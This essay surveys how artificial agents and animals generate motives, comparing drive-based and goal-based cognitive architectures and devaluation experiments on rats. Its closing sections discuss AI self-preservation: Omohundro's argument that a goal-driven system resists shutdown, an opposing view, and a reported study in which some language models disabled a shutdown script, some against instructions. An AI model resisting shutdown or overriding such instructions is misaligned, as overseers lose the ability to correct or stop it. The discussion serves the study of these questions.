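Designers have often tied where an agent's motives come from to how it pursues them. In *Providing Deliberation to Emotional Agents*, Pérez-Pinillos, Fernández and Borrajo observe that most earlier models of motivation and emotion relied on reactive problem solving, and propose a deliberative model instead. An experiment that compares a drive that leads straight to movement with a goal that leads to a plan can't show whether the source of the motive or the way the agent pursued it made the difference. Coddington kept the rover and its needs the same in both of her designs, but she mainly tested whether planners could find a plan.

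The planners in the survival experiments were also weak. Scheutz himself calls their mechanisms very simple, and both planning software and the chips that run it have improved greatly since 2001. A modern planner might find better routes using fewer resources, so the result against planning may well not hold today. The findings about hunger and latches are less affected, because neither experiment included a planner.

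These worlds are all simulated, and small changes to their rules can reverse a result, as removing reproduction did for hunger. Scheutz sees no objection in principle to running such experiments with robots, though many would be too complex or take too long. Robots also don't have offspring, and in the world with only one resource, hunger was worth having because it benefited offspring.

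## How have cognitive architectures combined the two?

Agents that do more than look for food usually need both drives and plans, and their designers have to decide how the two work together. Many designers have built cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories and processes intended for a wide range of tasks. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (Hawes, 2011) compares such designs by how they encode drives, generate goals and select goals. Another useful question is what determines whether a new reactive motive may interrupt a plan in progress.

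### Conditions in place of drives

*Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes how the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) handled simulated malfunctions in the space shuttle's Reaction Control System, the jets that turn the craft. Astronauts dealt with such faults by following set procedures, and PRS stores procedures of the same kind. Each has a body of steps and an invocation condition, which can be a new goal, a new fact or a combination of the two, so either a crew request or a warning alarm can start a procedure. PRS has no drives in the sense of variables that rise and fall, and the shuttle's needs are represented only in the invocation conditions that the engineers wrote.

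When a new fact invokes a procedure, PRS adopts that procedure as a new intention. The intention is reactive because a direct match produced it. When a step of an existing intention needs a further procedure, PRS stacks it on that intention, so each subgoal stays attached to the task it serves. These subgoals are only barely deliberative, because the engineers had already worked out which steps the task requires. If a procedure fails to achieve a subgoal, PRS tries each of the other applicable procedures once and then normally drops the subgoal. Georgeff and Ingrand point out that repeatedly retrying the same procedures could make a system loop indefinitely.

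By default, PRS runs a new intention before its existing ones. It can override this order with metalevel procedures, which deal with its own goals and intentions. In one shuttle example, a request for a pressure reading arrives while PRS is checking a pressure sensor that may be faulty. PRS finishes the check before answering, since an immediate answer might have passed on a false reading.

Metalevel procedures take time, so a system that invokes them often acts cautiously and one that rarely does so acts boldly. But even a cautious system notices events promptly, because PRS looks for new facts and goals after every primitive action, including the small steps of a metalevel procedure. Georgeff and Ingrand give a formula for the longest delay. Let *p* be the longest time that a primitive action takes, *n* the greatest number of events in a second, and *t* the longest time needed to find the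 procedures that match one event. During a cycle of length *R*, at most *nR* events arrive, and matching them takes *nRt*. So

*R* = *p* + *nRt*, which gives *R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*)

If a primitive action takes up to 0.1 seconds and matching an event takes up to 0.02 seconds, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) detects any event within 0.125 seconds when ten events arrive per second, and within 0.5 seconds when forty do. At fifty events per second, it can no longer keep up.

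PRS matches quickly because it compares facts directly with conditions and draws no conclusions from the facts unless a metalevel procedure does so. It may therefore fail to respond to two readings that are dangerous only in combination, unless an engineer wrote a condition that mentions both.

ICARUS, a later architecture, also uses conditions in place of drives, but it attaches them to goals. In its early versions, the top-level goals never changed. Choi, in *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, compares this to having a godly entity hand the agent its goals. He added a memory of general goals, each with a condition and a priority. These are three of them from a simulation of city driving:

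| Condition | Goal | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is ahead | Be stopped and clear of that pedestrian | 10 |
| A vehicle is ahead | Be clear of that vehicle | 5 |
| None | Cruise in the lane | 1 |

On every cycle, ICARUS infers what is true of its surroundings and nominates every goal whose condition holds. If three people step into the road, it nominates a separate goal for each person. Choi's earlier program had a single goal, to be clear of everyone, and could respond to only one pedestrian at a time.

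A goal disappears on the first cycle in which its condition no longer holds. This would have helped the playroom robot, which collected desires about balls that children had already put away. But the method also ties each goal to what the agent can currently detect. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the car may lose the goal of avoiding them when that goal is especially important. A programmer could prevent this by making the condition depend on a memory of the pedestrian.

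Conditions can also hold to a degree, which Choi uses to adjust the priorities:

present priority = default priority × degree of match

In his second scenario, an ambulance has a goal of obeying traffic signals when there is no emergency, with a priority of 2. Cruising has a priority of 1. The ambulance is waiting at a red light when the emergency level rises to 8 out of 10. The condition "no emergency" then holds only to degree 0.2, so the priority of obeying the signal falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is lower than the priority of cruising, so the ambulance drives through the red light. By the next junction, the emergency level has fallen to 3, which raises the priority of obeying signals to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and the ambulance obeys them again.

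The two goals tie at level 5, and above that level the agent runs red lights. This behavior follows from the two priorities and the scale, not from a rule that a programmer wrote. Someone who raised the priority of cruising to 1.5 for some other reason would also lower the level to 2.5. As in BOID, the outcome of a conflict depends on numbers that the designer set in advance, but here their consequences are harder to see.

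ICARUS acts on the goal with the highest priority first and can pursue other goals with whatever controls remain, so a conflict need not stop the less important activity. In one run, the car steers around a stopped vehicle while accelerating to return to its cruising speed.

Choi reports no performance figures. He argues that the new version makes programs simpler and behaviour more like a person's. He says the old and new programs behaved similarly at a high level, although the new one drove more smoothly. His runs are therefore better evidence that generating goals this way is convenient for programmers than that it makes an agent more successful.

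### Drives and feelings

CLARION, a model of human psychology developed by Ron Sun and his colleagues, has both drives and goals. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* proposes that an architecture needs implicit drives as well as explicit goals. In CLARION, implicit knowledge is usually held in neural networks and explicit knowledge in symbols and rules. The primary drives include low-level ones for bodily needs, such as food, and high-level ones for social needs. An agent can also acquire derived drives. CLARION generates explicit goals from all of these drives as the situation changes.

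In many CLARION models, a drive's strength depends on both the agent's deficit and what is around it:

strength of drive = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The gain and baseline are constants that can differ between individuals. A metacognitive part of the system then scores each possible goal by adding up the drives it would serve:

strength of goal = sum over the drives of (relevance × strength of drive)

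Suppose that a worker's hunger has a strength of 0.5 and the need for company 0.4.

| Possible goal | Relevance to hunger | Relevance to company | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at the desk | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Eat with a colleague | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Telephone a friend | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

CLARION chooses eating with a colleague because it serves two needs at once, although it isn't the best way to satisfy either. Tyrrell's network could also serve two needs with one action, but it stored no goals. CLARION produces an explicit goal that other parts of the system can use.

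The worker's goal is explicit but reactive. The relevance numbers may summarize much past experience of what lunches lead to, but the calculation includes no prediction of what this lunch would lead to. "Implicit" and "explicit" describe how CLARION represents something, and an explicit goal can have a reactive or deliberative origin.

Neither formula favours the goal that the agent is already pursuing. If hunger falls to 0.1 and the need for company stays at 0.4, lunch scores 0.39 and telephoning a friend scores 0.36, so a further small change could reverse their order. A modeller who wants the agent to finish its lunch has to add something, such as extra strength for the current goal or a latch like the one Rohlfshagen and Bryson tested.

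James Brooks, Wilson and Sun (2012) used CLARION to model a well-known air traffic control task in which people perform differently when an experimenter assigns them a goal. They argue that the assigned goal changes the balance between explicit and implicit processing. If they are right, a goal's source can have some influence on how people pursue it, although the earlier examples showed that it does not determine how an agent does so. Reproducing the effect in a model is only moderate evidence for their account, since other mechanisms could reproduce it too.

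LIDA, an architecture that Stan Franklin and his colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, uses feelings as motivators. It repeats the same cycle several times a second. Perception and memory build a description of the present situation, parts of that description compete for attention, and LIDA broadcasts the winner to the rest of the system. The broadcast brings up actions that might suit the situation, and LIDA selects one. Feelings such as hunger or pain make whatever they are attached to more likely to win the competition, and they also strengthen the actions that would relieve them.

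LIDA reacts within a single cycle but can deliberate over many. Franklin took the method of deliberation from William James's account of voluntary action. One process proposes a goal, and a timer starts when the proposal wins the competition for attention. Other processes may then object to the proposal or support it. If the time runs out without an objection, LIDA adopts the goal.

For example, hunger might lead to the proposal "go to lunch now" at a quarter to twelve. An objection wins a later cycle because there is a meeting at noon. The next proposal, to eat a biscuit, meets no objection and becomes a goal. Hunger prompted both proposals, but the biscuit became a goal only after the agent had considered the consequences of going to lunch. The motive to eat the biscuit is deliberative in the same modest sense as an option that Bratman's opportunity analyzer proposes and the agent then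 chooses.

In LIDA, feelings and deliberation can each override the other. Deliberation consists of ordinary cycles, so if the worker burns a hand on the kettle while thinking about lunch, the pain can win the next broadcast and interrupt the thought. An objection can stop a feeling from producing a goal, but only if it wins a broadcast before the timer runs out, which can be difficult when a strong feeling keeps winning them.

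### A layer that monitors the agent's own thinking

An agent may also form motives about its own mental processes. A student who notices that she has read the same page three times may want to stop thinking about last night's argument. Sloman's general scheme, CogAff, has a place for mechanisms that produce such motives. It sorts an architecture's mechanisms into nine categories, according to whether they serve perception, central processing or action, and whether they belong to a reactive, deliberative or "meta-management" layer. The meta-management layer observes, evaluates and tries to control the agent's internal processes.

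In H-CogAff, Sloman's proposed version of this scheme for the human mind, all three layers can generate motives. Thirst could come from the reactive layer, the intention to fill a bottle for tomorrow's walk from the deliberative layer, and the student's desire to stop brooding from the meta-management layer.

A motive from meta-management can be reactive or deliberative. If the student wants to concentrate simply because she notices she is distracted, the motive is reactive, even though it concerns her thoughts. If she wants to concentrate because she has worked out that she will otherwise fail tomorrow's exam, it is deliberative.

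Perception also has layers in the scheme. Sloman's examples are detecting a flash and seeing danger in a rotten tree. Detecting the trigger of a reactive motive can therefore take a lot of interpretation. A walker who sees that the tree is dangerous may want to get out from under it without reasoning about consequences, but an animal that could detect only light and movement would never have this motive.

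No layer of H-CogAff always prevails over the others. An alarm can override a plan in an emergency, and at other times a filter like the nursemaid's protects the plan. Meta-management can try to turn attention back to the plan, but it may fail, as in grief. Sloman remarks that a person's fear of an approaching wildebeest stampede can be more complex than a rabbit's, because the person may at once be running, judging whether the trees are close enough and noticing her own panic. H-CogAff is a design, not a working program, so no one has measured how often its layers would interfere with each other.

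### From a surprise to a goal

In PRS and ICARUS, the designer has to foresee which conditions should produce a goal. Goal-driven autonomy requires less foresight because the trigger is a violation of the agent's own expectations. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the framework together with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). When the agent observes something its plan did not lead it to expect, it looks for an explanation and then forms a goal in response.

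The warehouse robot could go through the cycle like this while delivering a pallet:

| Step | What happens in the warehouse | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| Expect | The plan to drive down aisle 5 predicts that the wheels will grip | Planning |
| Compare | The wheels slip, which does not match the prediction | Automatic |
| Explain | A cleaner, the robot's load or a leaking pipe could have wet the floor. No cleaner has been there, the load is dry and the puddle is growing, so the robot infers a leak | Reasoning |
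| Form a goal | The robot adopts the goal "the valve for aisle 5 is closed" | A rule or further reasoning |
| Manage goals | The robot compares the leak with the delivery and suspends the delivery | Comparison |

The comparison in the second step doesn't need a rule about leaks. It would also detect a missing shelf or a locked door, as long as the plan made a prediction about them. A robot that responded directly to the slipping wheels might slow down or dry the floor without stopping the leak.

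A goal from this cycle can be reactive or deliberative, depending on the fourth step. If the robot has a rule to call maintenance whenever it believes that a pipe is leaking, its goal is reactive, like the playroom robot's goal of fetching a ball for a child. If the robot instead works out that closing the valve would remove the cause of the puddle, its goal is deliberative. Goal-driven autonomy is hard to classify as either because both versions start with an automatic comparison and continue with reasoning.

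A surprise alone also doesn't show whether the robot needs to act. An aisle that is unexpectedly free of traffic contradicts the prediction, but it gives the robot no reason to form a goal. The designer must still supply some knowledge of which explained events are bad, and this knowledge serves the same function as drives in CLARION. Addison describes a variation, the "motivated rebel agents" framework, in which the cycle starts when an agent's goals conflict with its own motivations, and the agent changes its goals.

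Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in scenarios from a Navy training simulation and concluded that each component was necessary to its performance. This suggests that explaining surprises was worth the effort there. It may not be where surprises are frequent and mostly harmless, or where the agent has too little information to explain them correctly. If a cleaner had just mopped aisle 5 and the robot had no information about it, the robot would have closed the valve and delayed the pallet unnecessarily.

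Michael Cox and his colleagues built MIDCA (the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture), which places a similar cycle under the supervision of a second one. In the first cycle, the agent perceives the world, interprets its perceptions, evaluates its goals, commits to some of them, plans and acts. In one of the group's test worlds, the agent builds towers from blocks while an arsonist sets some of them on fire. A burning block can lead directly to the goal of putting out the fire. Explaining the fire can lead to the goal of catching the arsonist, which would also prevent later fires.

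The second cycle treats the first as its environment. It monitors the agent's reasoning and can form a goal about that reasoning when something goes wrong. For example, if the agent keeps failing to plan for a tower because a block is missing, the second cycle could replace the goal with one for a smaller tower. It can therefore override the first cycle, including any reactive goals in it. However, when a new goal conflicts with the current plan, the first cycle normally handles the conflict by choosing which of its goals to commit to.

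If the agent commits to the new goal, it needs to know what to do with the old one. A robot that suspends a delivery may have to put the pallet down safely and later check that the delivery still makes sense. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail the states of a goal as an agent carries out, suspends or abandons it.

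### Managing motives in a real flat

Hawes's survey ends by sketching a new framework for managing motives. He and his colleagues had already built a related framework into Dora, a robot that had to learn its way around a building after a short, incomplete tour. In *Dora The Explorer*, Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues (2010) based this earlier framework on the work of Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin. In Dora, reactive generators create goals, filters hold some back, and management processes choose which of the rest to send to a planner.

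Dora has one general drive, to know its surroundings completely and accurately. The designers encoded it as three goal generators. The first creates a goal to explore whenever the laser scanner detects free space that Dora hasn't visited. The second creates a goal to categorise any room that doesn't yet have a category such as "kitchen". Dora can do this by looking for typical objects. The third creates goals to revisit known places, in case Dora has missed something or something has changed.

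A correction to Dora's map can also produce a motive. If Dora misses a doorway, it may treat two rooms as one. When it detects the doorway later, it revises the map, and a room that now lacks a category triggers a new goal. Each generator also removes its goals when they are no longer justified, such as a goal to explore a place Dora has already visited.

Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues, in *Home Alone*, describe the rule for choosing among these goals. Dora compares them first by the number of previous attempts, with fewer attempts ranking higher. It separates ties by priority, and any remaining ties by weighing the expected gain in information against the distance to travel. Exploring and categorising have the same priority, and revisiting has a lower one. Three goals might rank as follows:

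| Rank | Goal | Previous attempts | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore the space behind the sofa | 0 | High |
| 2 | Revisit a place in the corridor | 0 | Low |
| 3 | Categorise the kitchen | 1 | High |

The rule stops Dora from repeatedly failing at one goal while neglecting the others. But a single failure outweighs any difference in priority. If Dora's search of the kitchen reaches its six-minute limit just before it would have found a kettle, Dora must make every untried corridor visit before it can search the kitchen again.

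The same management processes handle conflicts between a new goal and a plan in progress. Dora may pass an open door on its way to one goal, turn aside to explore the room beyond it, and readopt the first goal afterwards. The planner doesn't make that decision because it receives only the goals that these processes select. A person can overrule the robot by adjusting the filters, for example to hold back all goals of one type.

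Hawes and colleagues tested Dora in a flat with a kitchen, a corridor and two bedrooms, leaving one bedroom out of the tour. Dora explored and categorised all the rooms in 18 of 21 runs. In 15 of those runs, it recovered from at least one problem, such as an undetected door. In all three failures, Dora never registered any unexplored space in the omitted bedroom, so the generator had nothing to respond to. A robot that could reason that flats usually have more than one bedroom might have looked for it.

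Successful runs averaged about 26 minutes, of which Dora spent only 11 seconds planning. Giving the planner only the top-ranked goal probably helped. Coddington's planners, by comparison, had difficulty when they had to account for all the rover's motivations at once. *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management* (2010) compares the robot with and without the framework. It concludes that the framework simplifies the problems other parts of the robot have to solve and makes the robot's behaviour more robust when the world changes.

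*Incorporating Motivation in a Hybrid Robot Architecture* (Stoytchev and Arkin, 2004) describes a robot that had to follow people's commands and also keep them engaged. Its architecture included drives as a third component alongside a deliberative planner and a reactive controller.

### Agents that discover or propose goals

Dora's designers chose its goals of exploring places and categorising rooms in advance, but some newer systems have to discover what goals are available. The robot arm in *Dynamic Neural Curiosity Enhances Learning Flexibility for Autonomous Goal Discovery* (2024) learns to interact with simple objects. When an object attracts its attention, the arm tries actions on it until something changes, and that change becomes a possible goal to learn. The playroom robot similarly copied events into desires, but the arm has to cause the event first. The arm switches between discovering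 new goals and practising those it has found, under the control of a component modelled on a brain system that regulates attention.

Language models can also propose goals. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, gives a language model a description of its surroundings, its possessions and the tasks it has completed or failed. The model then suggests the next task. For example, if the agent has a wooden pickaxe and some stone, the model might suggest making a stone pickaxe. The designers instruct the model to suggest tasks that lead to as many different discoveries as possible, so each task serves a goal that the designers supplied.

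Voyager prompts its language model for a new task only after finishing or abandoning the current one. The proposals can be far more varied than Dora's, but this loop, unlike a drive, cannot post a new goal halfway through a task. To let the agent interrupt a task to escape from a monster, a designer would have to either add a reactive mechanism or slow the agent down by prompting the model for goals more often.

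An agent with so many possible goals also needs a way to choose among them. MAGELLAN, a method from 2025, trains a language-model agent to predict how fast it is improving at different goals, including ones it has not practised, so it can favour those where it is learning most. Because the agent selects goals for their expected benefit to learning, they are reward-based in the earlier sense, wherever the list of goals came from.

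### Which part can overrule which?

The older architectures differ most in how they protect a plan in progress. PRS and H-CogAff let urgent events interrupt it and use some form of self-monitoring to limit the disruption. ICARUS and Dora instead rank all their goals by one rule, so a plan continues only while its goal ranks high enough or, in ICARUS, while no higher-ranked goal is using the controls it needs.

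| Architecture | How it encodes needs | How it generates goals | How it selects goals | What a reactive motive does to a plan in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | In the conditions of stored procedures | A new fact or goal invokes a procedure | New intentions run first by default | Interrupts it, unless a metalevel procedure overrules the default |
| ICARUS | In goals with conditions and priorities | It nominates every goal whose condition holds | By priority times degree of match | Acts first if it has the higher priority; the plan may continue with the remaining controls |
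| CLARION | As implicit drives | It sets explicit goals from the strengths of the drives | By how well each goal serves the drives together | Can replace the plan's goal when the drives change |
| LIDA | As feelings | Feelings strengthen actions and prompt proposals | By competition for attention, and by objections within a time limit | Interrupts it by winning a broadcast; an objection can block the new goal |
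| H-CogAff | In motive generators in all three layers | Any layer can produce a motive | By an attention filter, then deliberation | Interrupts it by passing the filter or setting off an alarm; meta-management may restore attention |
| MIDCA | In knowledge of which events are problems | It responds to problems directly or explains a surprise | By committing to some of its goals | Can displace it if the agent commits to the new goal; the second cycle can change either goal |
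| Dora | In generators that respond to gaps in knowledge | Each gap triggers a goal | By attempts, then priority, then gain against cost | Can make the robot turn aside; it may readopt the old goal later |

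## How can an observer tell which process produced a motive?

An observer can find out why Dora is heading for the kitchen by looking up which generator posted the goal, but nobody can do that with a rat. An engineer can read every number in a trained neural network, but the numbers carry no labels such as "drive" or "subgoal". Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, note that choosing a goal is usually an internal event that researchers may be unable to observe directly, so they need ingenious experiments or analyses to study it.

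The basic test is to remove the larger goal a motive seems to serve, or make that goal worthless, and see whether the motive persists, since a subgoal should lapse with the goal above it.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives to its charger at two o'clock every day. An observer suspects it is preparing for a long delivery at three, and cancels the delivery. If the robot stays away from the charger, the delivery was probably the reason. If it charges anyway, a reactive rule is only one possible explanation.

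| Why the robot still charges | How the observer could check |
|---|---|
| A rule responds to the clock or the battery | Change the clock or the gauge reading |
| A delivery at five also needs a full battery | Cancel that one too |
| Charging began as a subgoal and has become a habit | Repeat the test on a robot that has charged only a few times |
| The robot has no information about the cancellation | Confirm that it received the message |

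Learning systems may form habits. Molinaro and Collins describe artificial agents that store a value for a subgoal once it has repeatedly led to success, and this value can remain after the reason for it is gone.

People also stick to a plan after it has stopped being the best one. In experiments that Molinaro and Collins review, participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had picked a target and planned a route, an apparently random disruption moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been quicker, but they typically kept going to their original target.

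A motive that disappears can also mislead an observer. If the robot stands idle because its delivery was cancelled, its charge may never fall far enough to trigger the battery rule. The motive to recharge then disappears along with the delivery, although recharging was never a means to the delivery.

Even a careful test shows only what a motive depends on now, which may not be what first produced it. The experienced driver's goal of leaving a larger gap would look reactive, even though it originally came from reasoning.

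### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, applied this test to hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

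Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Because the lever was disconnected, the rats had to rely on what they remembered about it. If it had still delivered food, they could have learned from pressing it that it now led to something nasty. A rat with only a link between seeing the lever and pressing it would have pressed as much as before, because that link contains no information about food.

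The result holds for moderately trained rats. After long training, the value of the food often stops affecting how much they press the lever, as one would expect if a subgoal had become a habit. An observer may therefore get different results from the same rat and lever in week one and week ten.

Balleine and Dickinson found a further complication in 1991, which Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride either at once or after a delay too long to produce an aversion. They wanted to separate two accounts of how illness changes the value of sugar:

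- On the signalling account, sugar becomes a sign that illness is coming. One pairing should then be enough to reduce pressing.
- On the "incentive learning" account, the pairing only makes sugar taste bad the next time. The rat has to taste it again to find that out, and until then it should press as before.

Only the rats that had retasted the sugar pressed less. So a rat that keeps pressing for spoiled sugar may be pursuing it as a means-ends planner would, using an outdated value, rather than acting from habit.

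Robert Rescorla then reported the opposite. His hungry rats could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After he paired one food with illness a single time, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it since.

Balleine and colleagues traced the disagreement to how close each action was to the food. In their apparatus, rats pressed a lever and then pushed a panel to reach the food, while Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. The rats pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again, and even when their lever pressing did not fall.

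To check this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, with half the rats learning the reverse order. Eight rats received lithium chloride at once and eight after six hours. In the next day's test, with no sugar available, the groups did not differ on the early action, but the rats with the aversion performed the final action less. In a second experiment, all the rats acquired the aversion, and half then tasted the sugar again while the others had water. Together the experiments gave this pattern:

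| | Aversion only | Aversion, then another taste of sugar |
|---|---|---|
| **Early action** | No detectable drop | Drops |
| **Final action, next to the sugar** | Drops | No further drop |

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the early action depends on the value the rat has experienced, as a planned action would. They conclude that the final action is influenced by a Pavlovian process, in which a cue for the food directly produces a response. If they are right, an observer who ran the persistence test without the extra taste would have misclassified both actions, because the one that persisted was closer to deliberation and the one that lapsed at once was closer to a reaction.

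Something similar had happened to Dickinson. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

### A lever the rats had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, reversed the test by making an unpleasant outcome valuable. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and the apparatus squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats soon turned away whenever that lever appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever. A third lever was followed by nothing.

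After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the twelve rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change. Once their sodium levels were back to normal, they partly avoided the salt lever again.

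This motive is hard to classify. It changed as soon as the value of salt did, and in the lever-pressing experiments such an immediate change was evidence that a rat was using knowledge of the outcome. But these rats had only bad memories of the taste, and gnawing the lever had never produced salt.

Model-free learning cannot explain the rats' behavior. A model-free learner stores a running estimate of how good each cue has been, with no record of what the cue leads to. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that this stored value would still have been negative after the injection. On this account, the rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted salt in their new state.

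Dayan and Berridge think the rats instead used a model, the knowledge that this lever means saltiness, and worked out its value afresh from the state of the body. They call this process model-based but still Pavlovian. They admit that an ordinary search through future outcomes would not have been enough, because the rats remembered intense saltiness only as bad. The model can predict the saltiness, but another process has to determine that it would now be good.

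Robinson and Berridge use a formula for that last step. Let *r* be the learned value of the cue, *κ* a factor for the present state of the brain and body, *V* the value of what comes later and *γ* a discount on it. Then

present pull of the cue = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*

If the state is the same as in training, *κ* is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose *r* is −3 and nothing comes later. If salt deficiency raises *κ* to 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the pull becomes −3 + 4.6, or about +1.6.

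As written, the formula would also make the third lever attractive, since adding 4.6 to a learned value of zero gives 4.6. But the rats kept ignoring that lever, so *κ* has to depend on what each cue predicts. The formula doesn't explain how the brain matches salt hunger to a cue for salt. Robinson and Berridge do stress that the effect was specific to the salt lever, but acknowledge that learning to nibble the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive.

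### Byrnes's explanation

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain with a view to AI safety, offers an account in which an innate circuit does the matching. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024), he divides the brain into two parts. A learning part builds up knowledge of the world and makes predictions. A "Steering Subsystem", in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of inborn circuits, and its only information about the future is a limited set of those predictions. For the salt experiment, he proposes that the steering part contains something like this rule:

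```
if the body is short of salt
and the learning part predicts a salty taste very soon:
    treat the present situation as good
```

The lever had come to predict a salty taste, and that prediction was the same on both days. The injection changed the body, which changed the inborn response to the prediction.

Byrnes compares this with an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with both the lever and the chain disconnected. The rats pressed more than they pulled only if they had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty. The others behaved as if they didn't know that sugar water would be especially good now that they were thirsty.

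Rats presumably also have an inborn circuit that makes drinking good when they are thirsty. Byrnes suggests that bodily predictions of this kind fade very quickly with time and distraction. The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the squirt, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. On this account, when it pressed, the prediction "about to drink" had not reached the circuit that could have used it. The same explanation fits Balleine's panel and Dickinson's watermelon, partly because Byrnes built it with such results in mind. He says he isn't trying to prove his framework right.

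His model also makes it harder to separate reaction from deliberation in animals. A thirsty rat with the relevant experience thinks of pressing the lever and then drinking, a learned predictor rates that idea highly because the rat is thirsty, and the rat acts on it. Imagining the steps is deliberative, but the rating is a fast, automatic response to the thought. If human planning works like this, every deliberative motive depends on a reactive process that made the plan attractive.

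The salt rats' approach is best classed as reactive, even on Dayan and Berridge's account. On that account, the model included what the lever predicted, but the approach did not depend on what approaching would achieve. Dayan and Berridge think such responses would probably have persisted even if responding had made sugar less likely or salt squirts more likely. An animal using means-ends reasoning should give up an action that defeats its purpose. A useful second test is therefore to change what the action leads to while keeping the outcome's value the same, since a response can vary with that value without depending on its own consequences.

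### Goals that an AI agent derives from its task

With trained AI agents, the question is often whether they have any motives that don't come from their instructions. Luc Beaudoin, whose thesis introduced generactivators, discusses this in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* (Beaudoin, 2026). He writes that many current systems can derive subgoals from a prompt, revise plans and recover from failures, but that this is different from generating their own top-level goals and managing them over time.

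Beaudoin imagines a household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses. It acquires the goal of summoning medical help and stops vacuuming. He says that this goal is not a subgoal of vacuuming, and the persistence test would support him, since the goal would remain if the vacuuming were cancelled. But the test would also have to rule out other parent goals, because calling for help could be a subgoal of a standing instruction from the maker to keep the owner safe. Only a robot that called for help without any such instruction, and without having learned a similar end in training, would clearly have the kind of generator he describes. Beaudoin calls these questions architectural rather than merely behavioural. The robot could call for help with or without such a generator, so its behaviour alone may not show which process produced the goal.

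Self-preservation is the motive people argue about most. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a system could come to protect itself without anyone building in a wish to survive:

1. The system has some goal and chooses actions by what it expects them to lead to.
2. If someone switches it off, it can do nothing more for that goal.
3. For almost any goal, staying on therefore makes success more likely.
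4. So the system will tend to resist being switched off, unless something counteracts this.

Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off because it can't play chess while it is off. He called such tendencies "drives", but in the terms used here self-preservation would be a subgoal.

The argument applies only if the system has a model in which being switched off is possible and affects its goal, and if that goal extends past the time of the shutdown. Similarly, Coddington's planner could foresee a flat battery only when its model included one.

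Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun took the opposing view, that a machine wants to survive only if people build that motive in or the machine learns it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, whereas machines did not. A language model could still learn something similar from its training text, since people wrote most of it and usually want to live.

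Omohundro's version implies that the motive's strength should change with the task. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 and the agent has a 90% chance of finishing it if it stays on. Staying on is then worth 9 if nobody else can do the job, but only 1 if a replacement would have an 80% chance of finishing it.

| Change to the task | If self-preservation is a subgoal | If it is built in or learned as an end |
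|---|---|---|
| The agent has finished and has nothing else to do | It lapses | It persists |
| An equally capable replacement will take over | It lapses | It persists |
| The task is to shut down | The agent switches itself off | The two motives conflict |

A result in the middle column would not prove that the agent had planned. Training could have produced a habit of removing whatever blocks an unfinished task. That habit would lapse once the task was done, even though the agent had never worked out what shutdown would prevent.

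### Changing a language model's instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with their own shutdown. The models were solving simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models then disabled the shutdown script and carried on, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

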